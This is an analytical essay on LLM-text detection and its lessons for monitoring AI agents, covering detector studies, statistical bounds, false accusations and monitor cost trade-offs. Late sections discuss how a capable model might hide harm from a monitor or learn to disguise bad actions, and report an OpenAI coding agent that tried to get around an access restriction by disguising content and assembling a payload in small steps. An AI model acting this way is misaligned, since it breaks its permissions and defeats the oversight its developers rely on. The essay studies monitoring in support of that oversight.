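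Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts*, used 15 models from three generations as both generators and detectors. Every model judged 1,000 human texts and 1,000 texts by each of the 15 models. The detectors got an instruction but no labelled examples. The table gives their average accuracy, and its last column gives their false-positive rate on the human texts.

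| Detectors | 2023–early 2024 generators | 2024–25 generators | 2026 generators | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023–early 2024 | 51.5% | 51.9% | 52.6% | 13.0% |
| 2024–25 | 61.8% | 61.9% | 57.7% | 36.5% |
| 2026 | 94.6% | 95.1% | 91.5% | 3.6% |

These results are quite different from those in the Grover table. Newer generators were somewhat harder to detect, by about 4 points for the two later generations of detectors. But the older detectors were almost as bad at judging models from their own generation, where there was little or no capability gap. The oldest detectors labeled most machine text as human regardless of which model wrote it, so newer generators' greater capability doesn't explain their poor performance.

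Models were also not consistently better at detecting their own text than text from other models of the same generation. Of the 15 models, four were significantly better, three were significantly worse, and the rest showed no clear difference. So Grover's advantage in detecting its own text doesn't seem to carry over to chatbots that haven't been trained as detectors.

Size alone did not help much either. Qwen2.5-72B was right 48.5% of the time and almost never flagged machine-written text. It is 24 times the size of the 3B version of EditLens. The two were tested on different datasets, so their scores aren't directly comparable, but no plausible difference in difficulty would explain why the much larger model did no better than guessing.

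The generations differ in both general ability and exposure to machine text. When developers trained GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the internet contained little text by chatbots, so these models had few chances to learn what it looks like. In *AI Has an Eye for AI*, the blogger n8programs tried to separate the two explanations by putting labelled examples in the prompt. Without examples, GPT-4 correctly classified 52% of 100 passages, half of them human. With four human and four machine examples, the same model classified 85% correctly.

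The examples also narrowed the gap between two recent models on a much harder set of 1,526 passages, all of which had fooled another model twice. Without examples, GPT-5.5 scored 86.8% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 72.9%. With eight examples of each kind, they scored 96.2% and 93.8%.

n8programs concludes that the older models lacked exposure, not intelligence. Pangram paid for the model usage and its chief executive suggested the idea, though it isn't obvious that the company gains from this conclusion. The conclusion does go slightly too far. GPT-5.5 reached 99% on the easier passages with examples, well above GPT-4's 85%, and learning a distinction from eight examples is itself something that more capable models tend to do better.

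The best evidence that general ability matters for detection comes from Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*. They tested 72 models released between July 2024 and November 2026, again without labelled examples. Accuracy at judging who wrote the prose rose from 55% for GPT-4o to 75% for GPT-5.2 and 94% for Claude Fable 5.2. Detection accuracy had a correlation of 0.94 with scores on a standard index of general capability, across the 61 models that had such a score. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship.

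The strongest models now match the best trained detector. On a larger collection, Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of fully machine-written texts, the same share as Pangram 4.1. It wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human texts, while Pangram flagged none. One of the researchers works at Pangram. The strongest models had probably been trained on some of the test texts, which are public, but they did nearly as well on stories that appeared after their training data ended.

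A correlation of 0.94 is strong, but it doesn't show that ability is the cause, because more capable models are usually newer and newer models have been trained on more machine text. Comparing models from about the same time is a better test. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 83% on prose, 11 points below Fable 5.2, and it is unlikely to have been trained on much less machine text. This suggests that ability itself matters, although the developers' training data may differ in ways outsiders can't check.

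Less capable models can apparently recognise plain machine text, but they fall further behind stronger models on texts that mix human and machine work. Qwen3.8 27B, a fairly small open model, recognised 99.6% of fully human texts and 89.5% of fully machine-written ones, against 100% and 96.5% for Fable 5.2. When a machine had written up or polished a person's ideas, Qwen noticed only 51% of the time and Fable 81%. Some of these texts had only a few changed words, so a miss is not always a serious error.

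Desai and colleagues also found a task on which a model's ability did not make up for a lack of exposure to the writing it was judging. They asked models to name the exact model behind a text. Fable 5.2 correctly named it for 64% of texts from three models released before mid-2025, but for only one of 1,792 texts from models released in 2026, whose writing could hardly have been in its training data. It usually attributed these newer texts to an older model from the same company.

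This evidence suggests that training on the right examples matters most. Changing the examples took a full-sized Grover detector from chance to 92% and GPT-4 from chance to 85%, without changing the size or general ability of either. General ability comes second. It lets a frontier model do without labelled examples, and it seems to help with texts that are part human and part machine. Size by itself is the poorest guide, since a larger size helped within the Grover family, made little difference to EditLens on the basic question, and hurt the detectors that relied on probabilities alone.

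People who build detectors can easily get the right examples. Anyone with access to a generator can ask it for 5,000 essays and know for certain where they came from.

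## The statistical limit on telling two sources apart

If a generator produced every possible text exactly as often as people do, no detector, however capable, could do better than guess. When machine text and human text differ only a little, a detector can do only a little better than guessing, and more training examples can't raise that limit. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) expresses this limit as a formula and argues that reliable detection becomes harder as language models advance.

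If detectors fail because of this statistical limit, a strong detector would have failed too, so the detector record is little evidence about weak monitors in particular.

### Total variation distance

Suppose a detector checks only whether a text contains a semicolon, and 70% of machine texts and 30% of human texts contain one (invented figures). The total variation distance (TV) between two sources is the largest difference between their probabilities for the same set of outcomes. The sources in this example differ by 40 percentage points on each of the two possible outcomes, so the TV is 0.4. TV ranges from 0, when the sources are identical, to 1, when they never produce the same outcome. The definition is the same for real writing, except that each possible text is an outcome.

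At a given threshold, a detector divides all possible texts into those it flags and those it leaves alone. The detection rate and the false-positive rate are the probabilities that a machine text and a human text, respectively, fall in the flagged set. Since TV is the largest gap between those two probabilities for any set whatsoever,

detection rate ≤ false-positive rate + TV

A detector that flags every text with a semicolon reaches this limit exactly, with a detection rate of 70% and a false-positive rate of 30%.

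The limit on AUROC follows. AUROC is the area under the curve that plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate, with both running from 0 to 1. The curve can never rise above the false-positive rate plus TV, or above 1. This ceiling climbs in a straight line from TV to 1 while the false-positive rate goes from 0 to 1 − TV, which gives an area of (1 − TV)(1 + TV)/2. Over the remaining stretch, of width TV, the ceiling stays at 1 and adds an area of TV. The total is the bound that Sadasivan and colleagues proved:

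AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

The table shows what the two bounds allow. Its last column gives (1 − TV)/2, the lowest possible share of wrong verdicts when half the texts come from each source.

| TV | Highest possible AUROC | Highest detection rate at 1% false positives | Lowest share of wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.595 | 11% | 45% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 51% | 25% |
| 0.9 | 0.995 | 91% | 5% |

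When the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text is 0.1, even the best detector does little better than chance. At a TV of 0.9, the AUROC can be almost perfect, but a detector that wrongly flags 1% of human texts must still miss at least 9% of machine texts.

Even an ideal detector may not reach the AUROC bound. In the semicolon example, the bound is 0.82, but the best possible AUROC is 0.70 because so many pairs of texts get the same score.

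These limits hold for every detector that sees the same evidence, including an ideal one that knows exactly how often each source produces each text. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) describes how the ideal detector would attribute each text to the source more likely to have produced it. It would still be wrong whenever the less likely source was the real one. Better algorithms and more training data can bring a real detector's accuracy closer to the ideal detector's, but not above it.

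Different evidence can help. Schnell points out that a watermark changes how the machine writes, which makes its text differ more from human text, and that a signed record of how someone produced a document adds information that the text lacks. An examiner who can ask questions has a further advantage over a detector that has only a finished essay. Each question can depend on the previous answer, so the examiner can look for the line of questioning under which people and machines differ most.

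### Adding up evidence

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, accept the bound but think it is too pessimistic in practice. Their example is a social media account run by either a bot or a person. An investigator can read hundreds of the account's posts, and a difference too small to identify the source from one post may be enough to identify it from all of them.

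Suppose 55% of a bot's posts and 45% of a person's have some feature. The TV is 0.1, so a verdict based on one post is wrong 45% of the time. Among 100 posts, a bot averages 55 with the feature and a person averages 45, and chance typically moves either count by about 5. An investigator who uses 50 as the cutoff is wrong about 16% of the time. With 400 posts, the averages are 220 and 180, chance moves the counts by about 10, and the error falls to about 2%. Quadrupling the number of posts quadruples the gap between the averages but only doubles the chance variation, so the number of samples needed grows roughly as 1/TV².

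Chakraborty and colleagues derive a general formula for the number of samples:

n = (1/TV²) × ln(2 / (1 − AUROC))

For a target AUROC of 0.99, this gives about 530 samples at a TV of 0.1 and about 53,000 at a TV of 0.01. The formula is slightly optimistic because its derivation assumes that the best detector always reaches the AUROC ceiling, and the semicolon example shows that it may not. Without that assumption, a similar proof guarantees an AUROC of 0.99 with about 920 samples instead of 530.

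The number of samples needed depends on the kind of difference as well as its size, and some differences are much easier to find than the formula suggests. Suppose that one machine text in ten contains something no person would ever write, and that the other nine are indistinguishable from human texts. The TV is again 0.1, but 44 texts are enough to find at least one giveaway 99% of the time, with no false accusations.

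The calculation also assumes that the samples are independent and all come from the same source. Sadasivan and colleagues object that the sentences of a document are often correlated, and that a teacher can't ask a student for many essays per assignment. Chakraborty and colleagues extend their result to dependent samples and find that detection is still possible but takes more samples. If every sample is a copy of the first, additional samples don't help. The objection about the number of essays seems right for homework but doesn't apply to a bot with thousands of posts.

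In one experiment, Chakraborty and colleagues gave a simple classifier two passages from the same source instead of one, and its AUROC rose from 0.73 to 0.97. In theory, if the classifier's scores were normally distributed, a second independent passage would have raised the AUROC only to about 0.81, so something else in the set-up probably contributed. The results of their other experiments are less surprising, with several detectors improving steadily as the text got longer.

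A single long text can also supply a lot of evidence, because every token adds a little. In *Limits of Detecting Text Generated by Large-Scale Language Models*, Varshney, Keskar and Socher (2020) worked out that, for a fixed false-positive rate, the best detector's miss rate falls roughly as e^(−nD). Here n is the number of tokens, and D is the amount by which the generator's log-perplexity on human text exceeds the lowest that any model could achieve. If D is 0.02, the miss rate after 300 tokens is around e^(−6), or 0.25%. If a better generator lowers D to 0.01, the miss rate is around e^(−3), or 5%.

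These are only order-of-magnitude estimates, and the calculation treats tokens as independent, which makes detection look easier than it is. Still, the formula gives a precise reason to expect better language models to be harder to detect. A model that predicts human writing more accurately has a smaller D, so text sampled directly from its predictions is closer to human writing.

### Whether better generators write more like people

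The bounds are theorems, but they do not show that the distance between human and machine text is small or shrinking. Sadasivan and colleagues say they are assuming that it shrinks, and they support the assumption with two experiments.

In the first, they invented a language in which every text was three tokens long and each token depended only on the one before. They trained small neural networks of different sizes on 20,000 of these texts. The language was simple enough that they could calculate the TV exactly. It fell as the networks got larger.

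The second experiment used real text. Nobody can estimate the probability of every possible English passage, so Sadasivan and colleagues divided the vocabulary into five groups and replaced each token with the number of its group. They then compared the sequences from GPT-2's output with those from WebText, a collection of web pages. The estimated TV fell steadily from the smallest GPT-2 model to the largest.

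Replacing words with group numbers can hide differences but can't create them, so the TV between the simplified sequences is at most the TV between the original texts. In the experiment this lower limit fell, but the true distance could have fallen, stayed the same or risen. GPT-2 is also a base model, trained to imitate text like that in WebText.

*Uncertainty in Authorship* (2025) goes further, describing convergence with human writing as "the intended goal of LLM training" and detection as a "transient phenomenon" that will work only until generators come close enough. That goal fairly describes base-model training but not instruction tuning, because a good assistant shouldn't write like a random sample of the internet.

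Several comparisons suggest that this later training moves machine text away from human text. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026) compared opening paragraphs from the New York Times with text from two generations of models. The newer, instruction-tuned models varied their grammar and especially their vocabulary less than both the journalists and the older base models did. The two generations differ in age as well as training, so this comparison alone can't show which is responsible. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) found that the model closest to human style in English was a base version of Llama 3.1. An old OpenAI base model, davinci-002, also did very well, even on a dimension of style where most other models failed. Xu and colleagues compared base and assistant versions of the same models, and their finding that detectors classify base-model text as human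 also supports this view.

There is some evidence on the other side. The review *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) cites a study of Japanese texts in which OpenAI's o1 wrote in a style closer to human writing than the earlier GPT-4o did. Both are assistants, so newer assistants may be converging on human style in at least some settings. However, the TV can still be large when two sources are close on a handful of stylistic measures, because a detector can use differences that those measures leave out.

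On this evidence, greater capability doesn't by itself bring a model's default writing closer to human text, though it may make the model better at imitating people when asked.

### Estimating the distance from detectors' mistakes

Nobody can calculate the TV between human and machine prose, but a detector's error rates put a floor under it. Rearranging the first bound gives

TV ≥ 1 − (false-positive rate + miss rate)

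A detector can make few mistakes only if the two sources are far apart in total variation distance. OpenAI's withdrawn classifier, which had a 9% false positive rate and missed 74% of AI-written text, shows only that this distance was at least 0.17. Better detectors give much higher lower bounds.

In Epoch AI's 2026 test, Pangram flagged none of 495 human passages and all 297 passages that models had written from a basic prompt. Error rates of zero would give a TV of 1, but a sample this size can't rule out small error rates. If a detector makes no mistakes in n independent cases, its true error rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. For the machine passages, that limit is 1%. The human passages came from only 99 authors, five passages each, and passages by one author resemble each other, so it is safer to count authors instead of passages, which gives a limit of 3%. Subtracting both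 limits from 1 gives a TV of at least about 0.96 between these two collections.

When the models imitated a particular author, Pangram missed 30 of 297 passages, or 10%, which gives a floor of 0.90, or about 0.83 with the same allowance for sample size. Epoch AI counted a "Mixed" verdict, meaning part human and part machine, as a miss. Pangram never returned that verdict on a human passage, so counting it as a flag adds no false positives. Doing so lowers the miss rate to 6% and raises the floor, before any allowance for sample size, to 0.94.

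In scientific writing, Pangram missed 25 of the 99 imitations. The floor on the distance there is 0.75, or a little under 0.6 after allowing for sample size, but the true distance could be larger. We can't tell from the error rate alone whether the imitations were closer to human scientific prose or Pangram missed differences that were there.

The models chose their own subjects, so the human and machine passages may have differed in topic as well as style. The floors still apply to these collections, but they may partly reflect differences in topic, which a detector could in principle have used. The earlier test by Jabarian and Imas is better in this respect because each machine passage was a counterpart to a human one. Pangram's error rates there, with a threshold fixed in advance, give a floor of about 0.97, and topic is unlikely to account for much of it.

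A floor for one group of writers may not hold for another. Garland (2026) argues in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* that there is no single human source, since each student writes differently and a university usually doesn't know how a particular student writes. The first bound then applies to each student separately. If the student who writes most like a machine is at a TV of 0.05 from it, and the university wants no student to face a false-positive rate above 1%, the detector can catch at most 6% of machine essays. That limit holds even if nearly all the other students write nothing like a machine.

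Garland also derives a lower bound on the false-positive rate averaged across students. If 10% of students write within a TV of 0.05 of the machine, any detector that catches 80% of machine essays must flag at least 0.10 × (0.80 − 0.05), or 7.5%, of all honest essays. The example is hypothetical, and nobody has measured how many students write that close to the machine.

The same inequality also works in the other direction. Pangram caught practically all of the plainly prompted text in Epoch AI's test, with a false-positive rate of at most 3%. If the 99 authors are typical of some larger group, no more than about 3% of that group can write within 0.05 of plain machine text. But the 99 were well-known bloggers, scientists and fiction writers. The writing of students who summarise an assigned article in a second language might well be closer to machine text.

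Garland suggests that 5% to 20% of students at diverse universities may be in this position, partly because detectors in 2023 wrongly flagged most of a set of essays by non-native English speakers. That inference is weak because, as Garland explains elsewhere in the paper, a classifier that succeeds proves that two sources are far apart, but one that fails may just be a bad classifier.

The free RoBERTa classifier in Jabarian and Imas's test was a bad classifier in this sense, since Pangram separated the same texts almost perfectly. The evidence about OpenAI's withdrawn classifier is less direct, because nobody ran it on the texts that later detectors were tested on. But Binoculars' results in early 2024 on three collections of ChatGPT's texts imply that the TV for those collections was at least 0.90. At least some of ChatGPT's early writing was therefore far from human writing, and the detectors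 of 2023 probably failed because they missed the differences.

### Limits of information and limits of ability

A judge may fail because the evidence doesn't contain the answer, or because the judge can't work it out. Total variation distance (TV) measures only the first limit. For example, the output of a cryptographic random-number generator can be far from truly random in TV, yet no judge with a feasible amount of computing power is believed to be able to tell the difference.

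A computer can't easily produce truly random numbers, so it usually starts from a short random seed and expands it by a fixed procedure. If the seed has 128 bits and the output has 1,000, the generator can produce at most 2^128 of the 2^1000 possible outputs. A truly random string of 1,000 bits has a chance of at most 1 in 2^872 of being one of them, so the TV between the two sources is almost exactly 1. Someone who tried every seed could tell the sources apart almost without error, but at a billion billion seeds per second that would take about ten trillion years. Cryptographers know of no efficient shortcut for a well-designed generator.

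This matters for text detection because language models use pseudorandom numbers to choose their words. John Kirchenbauer and colleagues, who developed a widely studied watermark, objected that the TV between human and machine text must therefore be almost 1 and that the AUROC bound rules out nothing. Sadasivan and colleagues replied that no practical detector could exploit this difference without the seed. They defined a computational version of TV, the largest difference in probability that any efficient test can find, and showed that nearly the same bound holds. A model's use of pseudorandom numbers then has a negligible effect on what a practical detector can achieve.

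The definition can be narrowed further, from all efficient tests to those a particular monitor can run. The distance that matters for that monitor is the largest difference those tests can find, which can never exceed the true TV but may be much smaller. Even a simple program that has the seed can run a test that is unavailable to the most capable monitor without it.

Zellers and colleagues' experiments with Grover may show this kind of shortfall. If the generator never used its least likely tokens and people did, the TV was nearly 1. Yet the smallest Grover detector's accuracy against the largest generator corresponds to a detection rate only about 43 percentage points above its false-positive rate. For the largest detector, the gap was about 83 points. Both detectors had the same evidence, so the difference between their results came entirely from ability or from familiarity with the generator.

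A weak monitor of a strong model faces both the statistical limit and the limit of its own ability, but only the second comes from its being weak. If the record of a model's actions looks the same whether or not the actions are harmful, a stronger monitor won't help, and the developer needs a better record. If the record does contain a difference, a stronger monitor may find it where a weaker one doesn't. For example, the code of a long program with a hidden flaw determines what the program will do, whether or not the monitor can follow it. The bound of Sadasivan and colleagues applies to weak and strong monitors alike, so it doesn't support the claim that weak monitors are worse.

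### Why harmful conduct need not come to resemble harmless conduct

Even if machine text converges with human text, harmful actions need not converge with harmless ones. Developers train base models to match human writing, and an essay can match it perfectly and still serve its purpose, but a harmful action must have a harmful effect. For example, if the monitor receives a complete and accurate log of file operations, every run that destroys a company's backups produces a different log from every run that preserves them. The TV between the two kinds of log is therefore 1, however capable the model is.

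The argument depends on what the log contains. If the monitor sees only the model's summary, "clean-up complete", the harmful and harmless runs may look identical, and the TV could be 0. The same can happen when the harm depends on facts outside the log. For example, a monitor that doesn't know who owns an outside address can't tell whether a file was sent to a client, which is fine, or to a competitor, which is serious.

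A capable model trying to avoid detection would try to cause harm in ways that the record doesn't capture or the monitor can't interpret. Developers could also accidentally bring the two kinds of conduct closer together. If they train a model to avoid whatever its monitor flags, the model may learn to disguise bad actions instead of avoiding them. So conduct could converge too, but through concealment or this kind of training, whereas base models are trained to imitate human text from the start.

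Accumulating evidence also helps less in monitoring than in text detection. If a model misbehaves in one task out of a hundred and the monitor always recognises the misbehaviour, about 300 tasks give a 95% chance of catching it at least once. That works well for a developer deciding whether to trust the model, but it doesn't help if the first bad action does irreversible damage, because the monitor then has to judge correctly from a single case.

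## False alarms and rare events

Much of the distrust of text detectors comes from false accusations, and the best-known evidence is a small experiment. Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023), in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, ran seven widely used detectors on essays written by humans. Of these, 91 came from a Chinese educational forum and were written for the TOEFL, a test of English as a foreign language. The other 88 were by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors flagged 61.2% of the TOEFL essays and 5.2% of the American ones. Of the 91 TOEFL essays, 89 were flagged by at least one detector and 18 by all seven.

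Those 18 essays had lower perplexity than the rest. A learner with a limited vocabulary tends to choose common words, which a language model predicts easily. To test whether this caused the false flags, Liang and colleagues asked ChatGPT to make the word choices in the TOEFL essays sound more like a native speaker's. The average false-positive rate fell to 11.8%. When ChatGPT simplified the American essays, the rate rose from 5.2% to 56.7%.

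The researchers counted every flag as an error, which is debatable for essays that ChatGPT had reworded. But treating those flags as correct would make the detectors look worse, because they flagged the human originals five times as often as the machine-edited versions.

The study was small, and its two groups of writers differed in age and topic as well as language. Most of the seven detectors were built on GPT-2, which was already four years old.

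### What later tests found

Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026), in *Different Time, Different Language*, ran Plagramme, a commercial detector, on the same essays. It flagged 21 of the 91 TOEFL essays (23%) and none of the American ones. The gap between the groups is still large, but the best of the seven detectors in 2023 had flagged 48% of the TOEFL essays. Some of this improvement may not be real, because the essays have been public since 2023 and a developer could have trained on them. Plagramme's scores barely correlated with how predictable the essays were, so something else must explain the remaining gap.

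Al Ali and colleagues found no consistent bias against learners of Czech. The detector Plagramme flagged two of 100 essays by learners and one of 100 by native-speaking schoolchildren. The learners' essays were less predictable than the children's. Grammatical mistakes make a text harder to predict, while a smaller vocabulary makes it easier. The mistakes apparently had the larger effect in Czech, which has many word endings to get wrong.

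The most reassuring result for English comes from university admissions. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) ran GPTZero on nearly 7,500 applications to an American master's programme in public policy, each with five essays. GPTZero flagged virtually nobody in the three admissions cycles before applicants could have made much use of ChatGPT. Isley and colleagues found no sign of a higher false-positive rate for international applicants or for those who had taken an English test. However, they counted only GPTZero's high-confidence verdicts, and applicants to a competitive English-language programme usually write English well.

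Free detectors can produce far more false alarms. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) tested 13 of them on academic manuscripts written by non-native speakers between 2018 and 2022. Binoculars flagged almost none. Four simple detectors based on word probabilities each flagged at least 99.8%, and a RoBERTa classifier flagged 93%. The study had no comparable manuscripts by native speakers, so these figures don't measure bias against non-native speakers. A detector that flags nearly everything may just have a threshold unsuited to academic prose.

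Every manuscript also had a second version, which a professional editor had corrected. The editing raised Fast-DetectGPT's false-positive rate from 25% to 32% and lowered that of MAGE, a trained classifier, from 17% to 8%. So more fluent English doesn't reliably protect a writer from being falsely flagged, and the same corrections can cause one detector to flag a manuscript and another to clear it.

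The evidence about other groups is thinner. Chambers and Kelley (2026), in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, compared about 60,000 Reddit posts from autism forums and general ones. OpenAI's 2019 detector for GPT-2 output flagged 1.9% of the autism-forum posts and 1.5% of the others. When they cut every post to 300 words, the figures were 1.7% and 1.2%. The difference is statistically significant but small, and it may not hold for current detectors.

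Chambers and Kelley also cite a 2023 survey in which 10% of American teenagers said someone had falsely accused them of using AI for schoolwork. Black teenagers reported this twice as often as white or Latino ones. Some of those accusations may have come from a teacher's own suspicion, and removing detectors would not prevent those. Admissions staff whom Isley and colleagues asked to judge who wrote an essay reached an AUROC of only 0.70. Of the essays the staff thought were more likely AI than human, GPTZero classified only about two-thirds as machine-written.

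### Accusations that nobody can settle

In October 2026, the Zimbabwean writer Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza won the Caine Prize for African Writing with a short story. The detector Pangram flagged almost all of it as machine-generated, according to The Week's *Pangram* (2026), a digest of press coverage. Kundizeza says the story is entirely his own work. Pangram's maker reports a very low false-positive rate, but that rate is an average over many writers and kinds of text, so it can't show whether the flag on a particular story is a false positive.

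An average false-positive rate can hide large differences between genres. In Epoch AI's test, Originality.ai wrongly flagged 19 of 495 human passages, or 4%. Sixteen of the 19 were fiction, so its false-positive rate was 10% for fiction and 1% for blogs and scientific writing. GPTZero and Pangram flagged none of the 495.

A writer who disputes a flag can seldom prove anything by retesting the text. In July, someone accused the essayist Freddie deBoer of using AI in an old post because Pangram had classified a passage of about 300 words as 100% machine-written. In *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken*, deBoer (2026) reports that he then submitted the whole post, about 5,000 words, and Pangram classified it as 100% human. He could also split the flagged passage into pieces that Pangram classified as human.

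The first contradiction may come from how the detector handles long texts. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) describes an earlier version of Pangram as scoring a text in segments before giving an overall verdict. A single suspicious segment may not change the verdict on a long essay, but this explanation doesn't tell us which verdict was right.

An accuser who can choose what to test also has many chances to get a false flag. Suppose, for illustration, that a detector wrongly flags one in 200 short human-written passages. Someone who checks 1,000 such passages from a prolific writer's archive should expect about five false flags, and needs only one to make an accusation. An honest applicant who submits five essays has about a 2.5% chance of being flagged at least once, if the detector's mistakes are independent.

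A flag can harm a writer even when no formal accusation follows. NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026) describes Sally McGraw, a ghostwriter who sent a writing sample to a prospective client. The client replied that several detectors had flagged it. McGraw says she wrote it all herself and believes the flags lost her the job, but the client told NPR that the decision was based on experience and fit. McGraw now avoids em dashes and sometimes leaves out commas so that her prose looks less like AI writing.

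Neil Clarke, who edits the science-fiction magazine *Clarkesworld*, told NPR that submissions "should end in rejection, not an accusation". He doesn't screen manuscripts with detectors, but thinks some could help overwhelmed editors who check the results. An editor who follows this advice makes just as many mistakes, but each does less harm because the writer only loses a sale, as most submitters do anyway, without being publicly discredited.

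### Why most alarms about rare events are false

AI-text detectors used on student writing look for something common, an advantage that monitors of AI agents usually lack. In the 2025 admissions cycle, GPTZero flagged at least one essay from 56% of the applicants in Isley and colleagues' study. Suppose half of 1,000 essays are machine-written, and a detector catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It will flag 450 machine-written essays and five human ones, so about 99% of its flags will be correct.

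Suppose that a monitor with the same error rates as the essay detector checks 10 million runs by AI agents, of which 100 are harmful. These figures are also invented. The monitor catches 90 of the harmful runs, but it also flags 1% of the 9,999,900 harmless ones, which makes about 100,000 false alarms. Fewer than one alarm in 1,000 is genuine.

The difference comes from the base rate, the share of all cases that are guilty. If d is the detection rate, f the false-positive rate and b the base rate, then

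share of alarms that are genuine = d × b / (d × b + f × (1 − b))

In the essay example b is 0.5, and in the agent example it is 0.00001. When b is that small, improving the detection rate barely changes the share of alarms that are genuine. A monitor that caught all 100 harmful runs would still raise about 1,000 false alarms for each genuine one. Reducing the false-positive rate helps much more. At a rate of 0.01%, the monitor raises about 1,000 false alarms in total, and one alarm in 12 is genuine. For half the alarms to be genuine, the false-positive rate would have to be about nine in a million.

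Even a very capable monitor can produce mostly false alarms if misconduct is rare enough. A weaker monitor may do worse because its false-positive rate is higher.

### Adding a second check

The usual remedy is to have a cheap monitor check every run and a more expensive one check only the runs the first flags. Suppose the second monitor also catches 90% of the harmful runs it sees and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. It passes on about 1,000 of the roughly 100,000 false alarms it receives, and 81 of the 90 harmful runs.

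| Monitoring of 10 million runs, 100 of them harmful | Harmful runs caught | False alarms | Genuine share of alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check, 1% false positives | 90 | about 100,000 | 0.09% |
| One check, 0.01% false positives | 90 | about 1,000 | 8% |
| Two checks, 1% false positives each | 81 | about 1,000 | 7% |

The second check removes 99% of the false alarms but misses nine more runs. It also costs little, because it reads only 1% of the runs. If the first check costs one cent per run and the second costs a dollar, using both costs about $200,000, compared with $10 million for running the second check on all 10 million runs.

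These totals assume that the two checks make unrelated mistakes, which is optimistic. If one monitor wrongly flags a harmless run, such as a clean-up that deletes old backups, another probably will too. If the second check wrongly flags 10% of the harmless runs it receives instead of 1%, about 10,000 false alarms remain.

The second check can remove the first monitor's false alarms, but it can't catch harmful runs that the first monitor didn't flag. A developer should therefore give the first monitor a low threshold. If a lower threshold raised the first monitor's detection rate to 98% and its false-positive rate to 5%, the two checks together would catch 88 harmful runs instead of 81. The second check would then have to read about 500,000 runs, and about 5,000 false alarms would remain. A weak model may do well enough as the first monitor, since it is cheap to run and the second check can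 correct its false alarms. But if it misses a whole kind of misconduct, later checks won't catch it either.

The newspaper study ran GPTZero on 500 articles that Pangram had labelled as machine-written, and GPTZero classified 108 of them as human. An editor who acted only when both detectors agreed would drop 22% of Pangram's flags. The articles' true authorship is unknown, but Pangram's false-positive rate in other tests is so low that GPTZero probably missed most of the 108. The editor would let many machine-written articles through to protect a few honest journalists, if any. That may still be the right choice when a person's reputation is at stake.

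### What a false alarm costs

Whether 100,000 false alarms are too many depends on what happens after each one. A developer can pause a flagged run, repeat it under closer supervision or ask someone to read the log. These steps take some time, but they let the developer investigate before deciding whether the agent misbehaved. The log usually records what the agent did, whereas an essay rarely shows how its author wrote it.

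Suppose that paying a person to read a flagged run costs $20, that the reader always judges correctly, and that each harmful run does $1 million of damage unless someone stops it. With a single check at a 1% false-positive rate, reading every alarm costs about $2 million and prevents $90 million of damage, which is well worth the money even though more than 99.9% of the alarms are false. The same error rate would be indefensible if each alarm were an accusation of cheating, because 100,000 honest students would be accused in order to catch 90 cheats.

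On these assumptions, the second check isn't worth having. It saves about $1.9 million, mostly in readers' time, but misses nine harmful runs that would do $9 million of damage. It would be worth having only if each missed run cost less than about $200,000. A developer may need it anyway, because 100,000 readings of 20 minutes each would keep about 17 people busy for a year. People who see 1,000 harmless runs for every harmful one may also stop reading carefully.

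A university may reasonably set a very strict limit on false accusations and accept that it will miss a lot of AI-written text. A developer that can review alarms with little effort should tolerate far more false alarms, particularly if a miss could be disastrous.

All this assumes that someone reviews the alarm in time. If an agent deletes the backups before anyone reads the alarm, the review can only help prevent the next case. A monitor that blocks suspicious actions before they happen avoids this problem, but then every false alarm interrupts legitimate work.

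### OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents

In March 2026, OpenAI described how it monitors the coding agents its own staff use. The system had by then been operating for five months and had checked tens of millions of runs, according to *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026). It reads the whole conversation, including the agent's reasoning, within 30 minutes of the end of a session. It then assigns suspicious cases a category and a severity level and sends them to people for review.

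No real conversation led to an alert of the highest severity. About 1,000 conversations led to alerts of moderate severity, or around seven a day, which a small team can read. Many of these alerts came from OpenAI's own red-teaming, in which staff deliberately try to provoke misconduct.

OpenAI did not publish a false-positive rate, but these figures put an upper limit on it. If there were at least 20 million runs, 1,000 alerts amount to at most one per 20,000 runs, or 0.005%. Even if every alert was false, the false-positive rate for moderate alerts was no higher than about 0.005%. This limit doesn't cover alerts of lower severity. A low alert rate also doesn't show by itself that a monitor works well, since a monitor that never raised an alert would have a false-positive rate of zero.

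Some of the alerts were useful. In one case, an agent received the message "Access is denied" and tried several ways around the restriction. It disguised suspicious content and built a payload in small steps so that no single step looked alarming, before settling on an approach that respected the restriction. OpenAI found that the wording of its own instructions had encouraged this behavior and changed them, which made similar incidents less frequent but did not end them. Investigating an alert can be worthwhile even when the agent did no damage and the staff member whose session raised it is not under suspicion. It does reduce privacy somewhat, because a person reads a conversation that would otherwise have stayed unread.

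OpenAI built the monitor with GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of its most capable models at the time, so the low alert rate doesn't show that a much weaker monitor could do the same work. It does show that a monitor can check agents' work on a very large scale without overwhelming its operators with serious alerts.

The monitor's miss rate is harder to estimate. OpenAI reported that the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, as well as others they had not. Tarre does not give the number of employee reports, and the estimate depends heavily on it. If there were 30, and they were a fair sample of all misconduct, the monitor could still be missing up to 10% of cases. They probably weren't a fair sample, because employees notice conspicuous misconduct, which is presumably also the easiest for a monitor to catch. Both could miss a well-hidden action.

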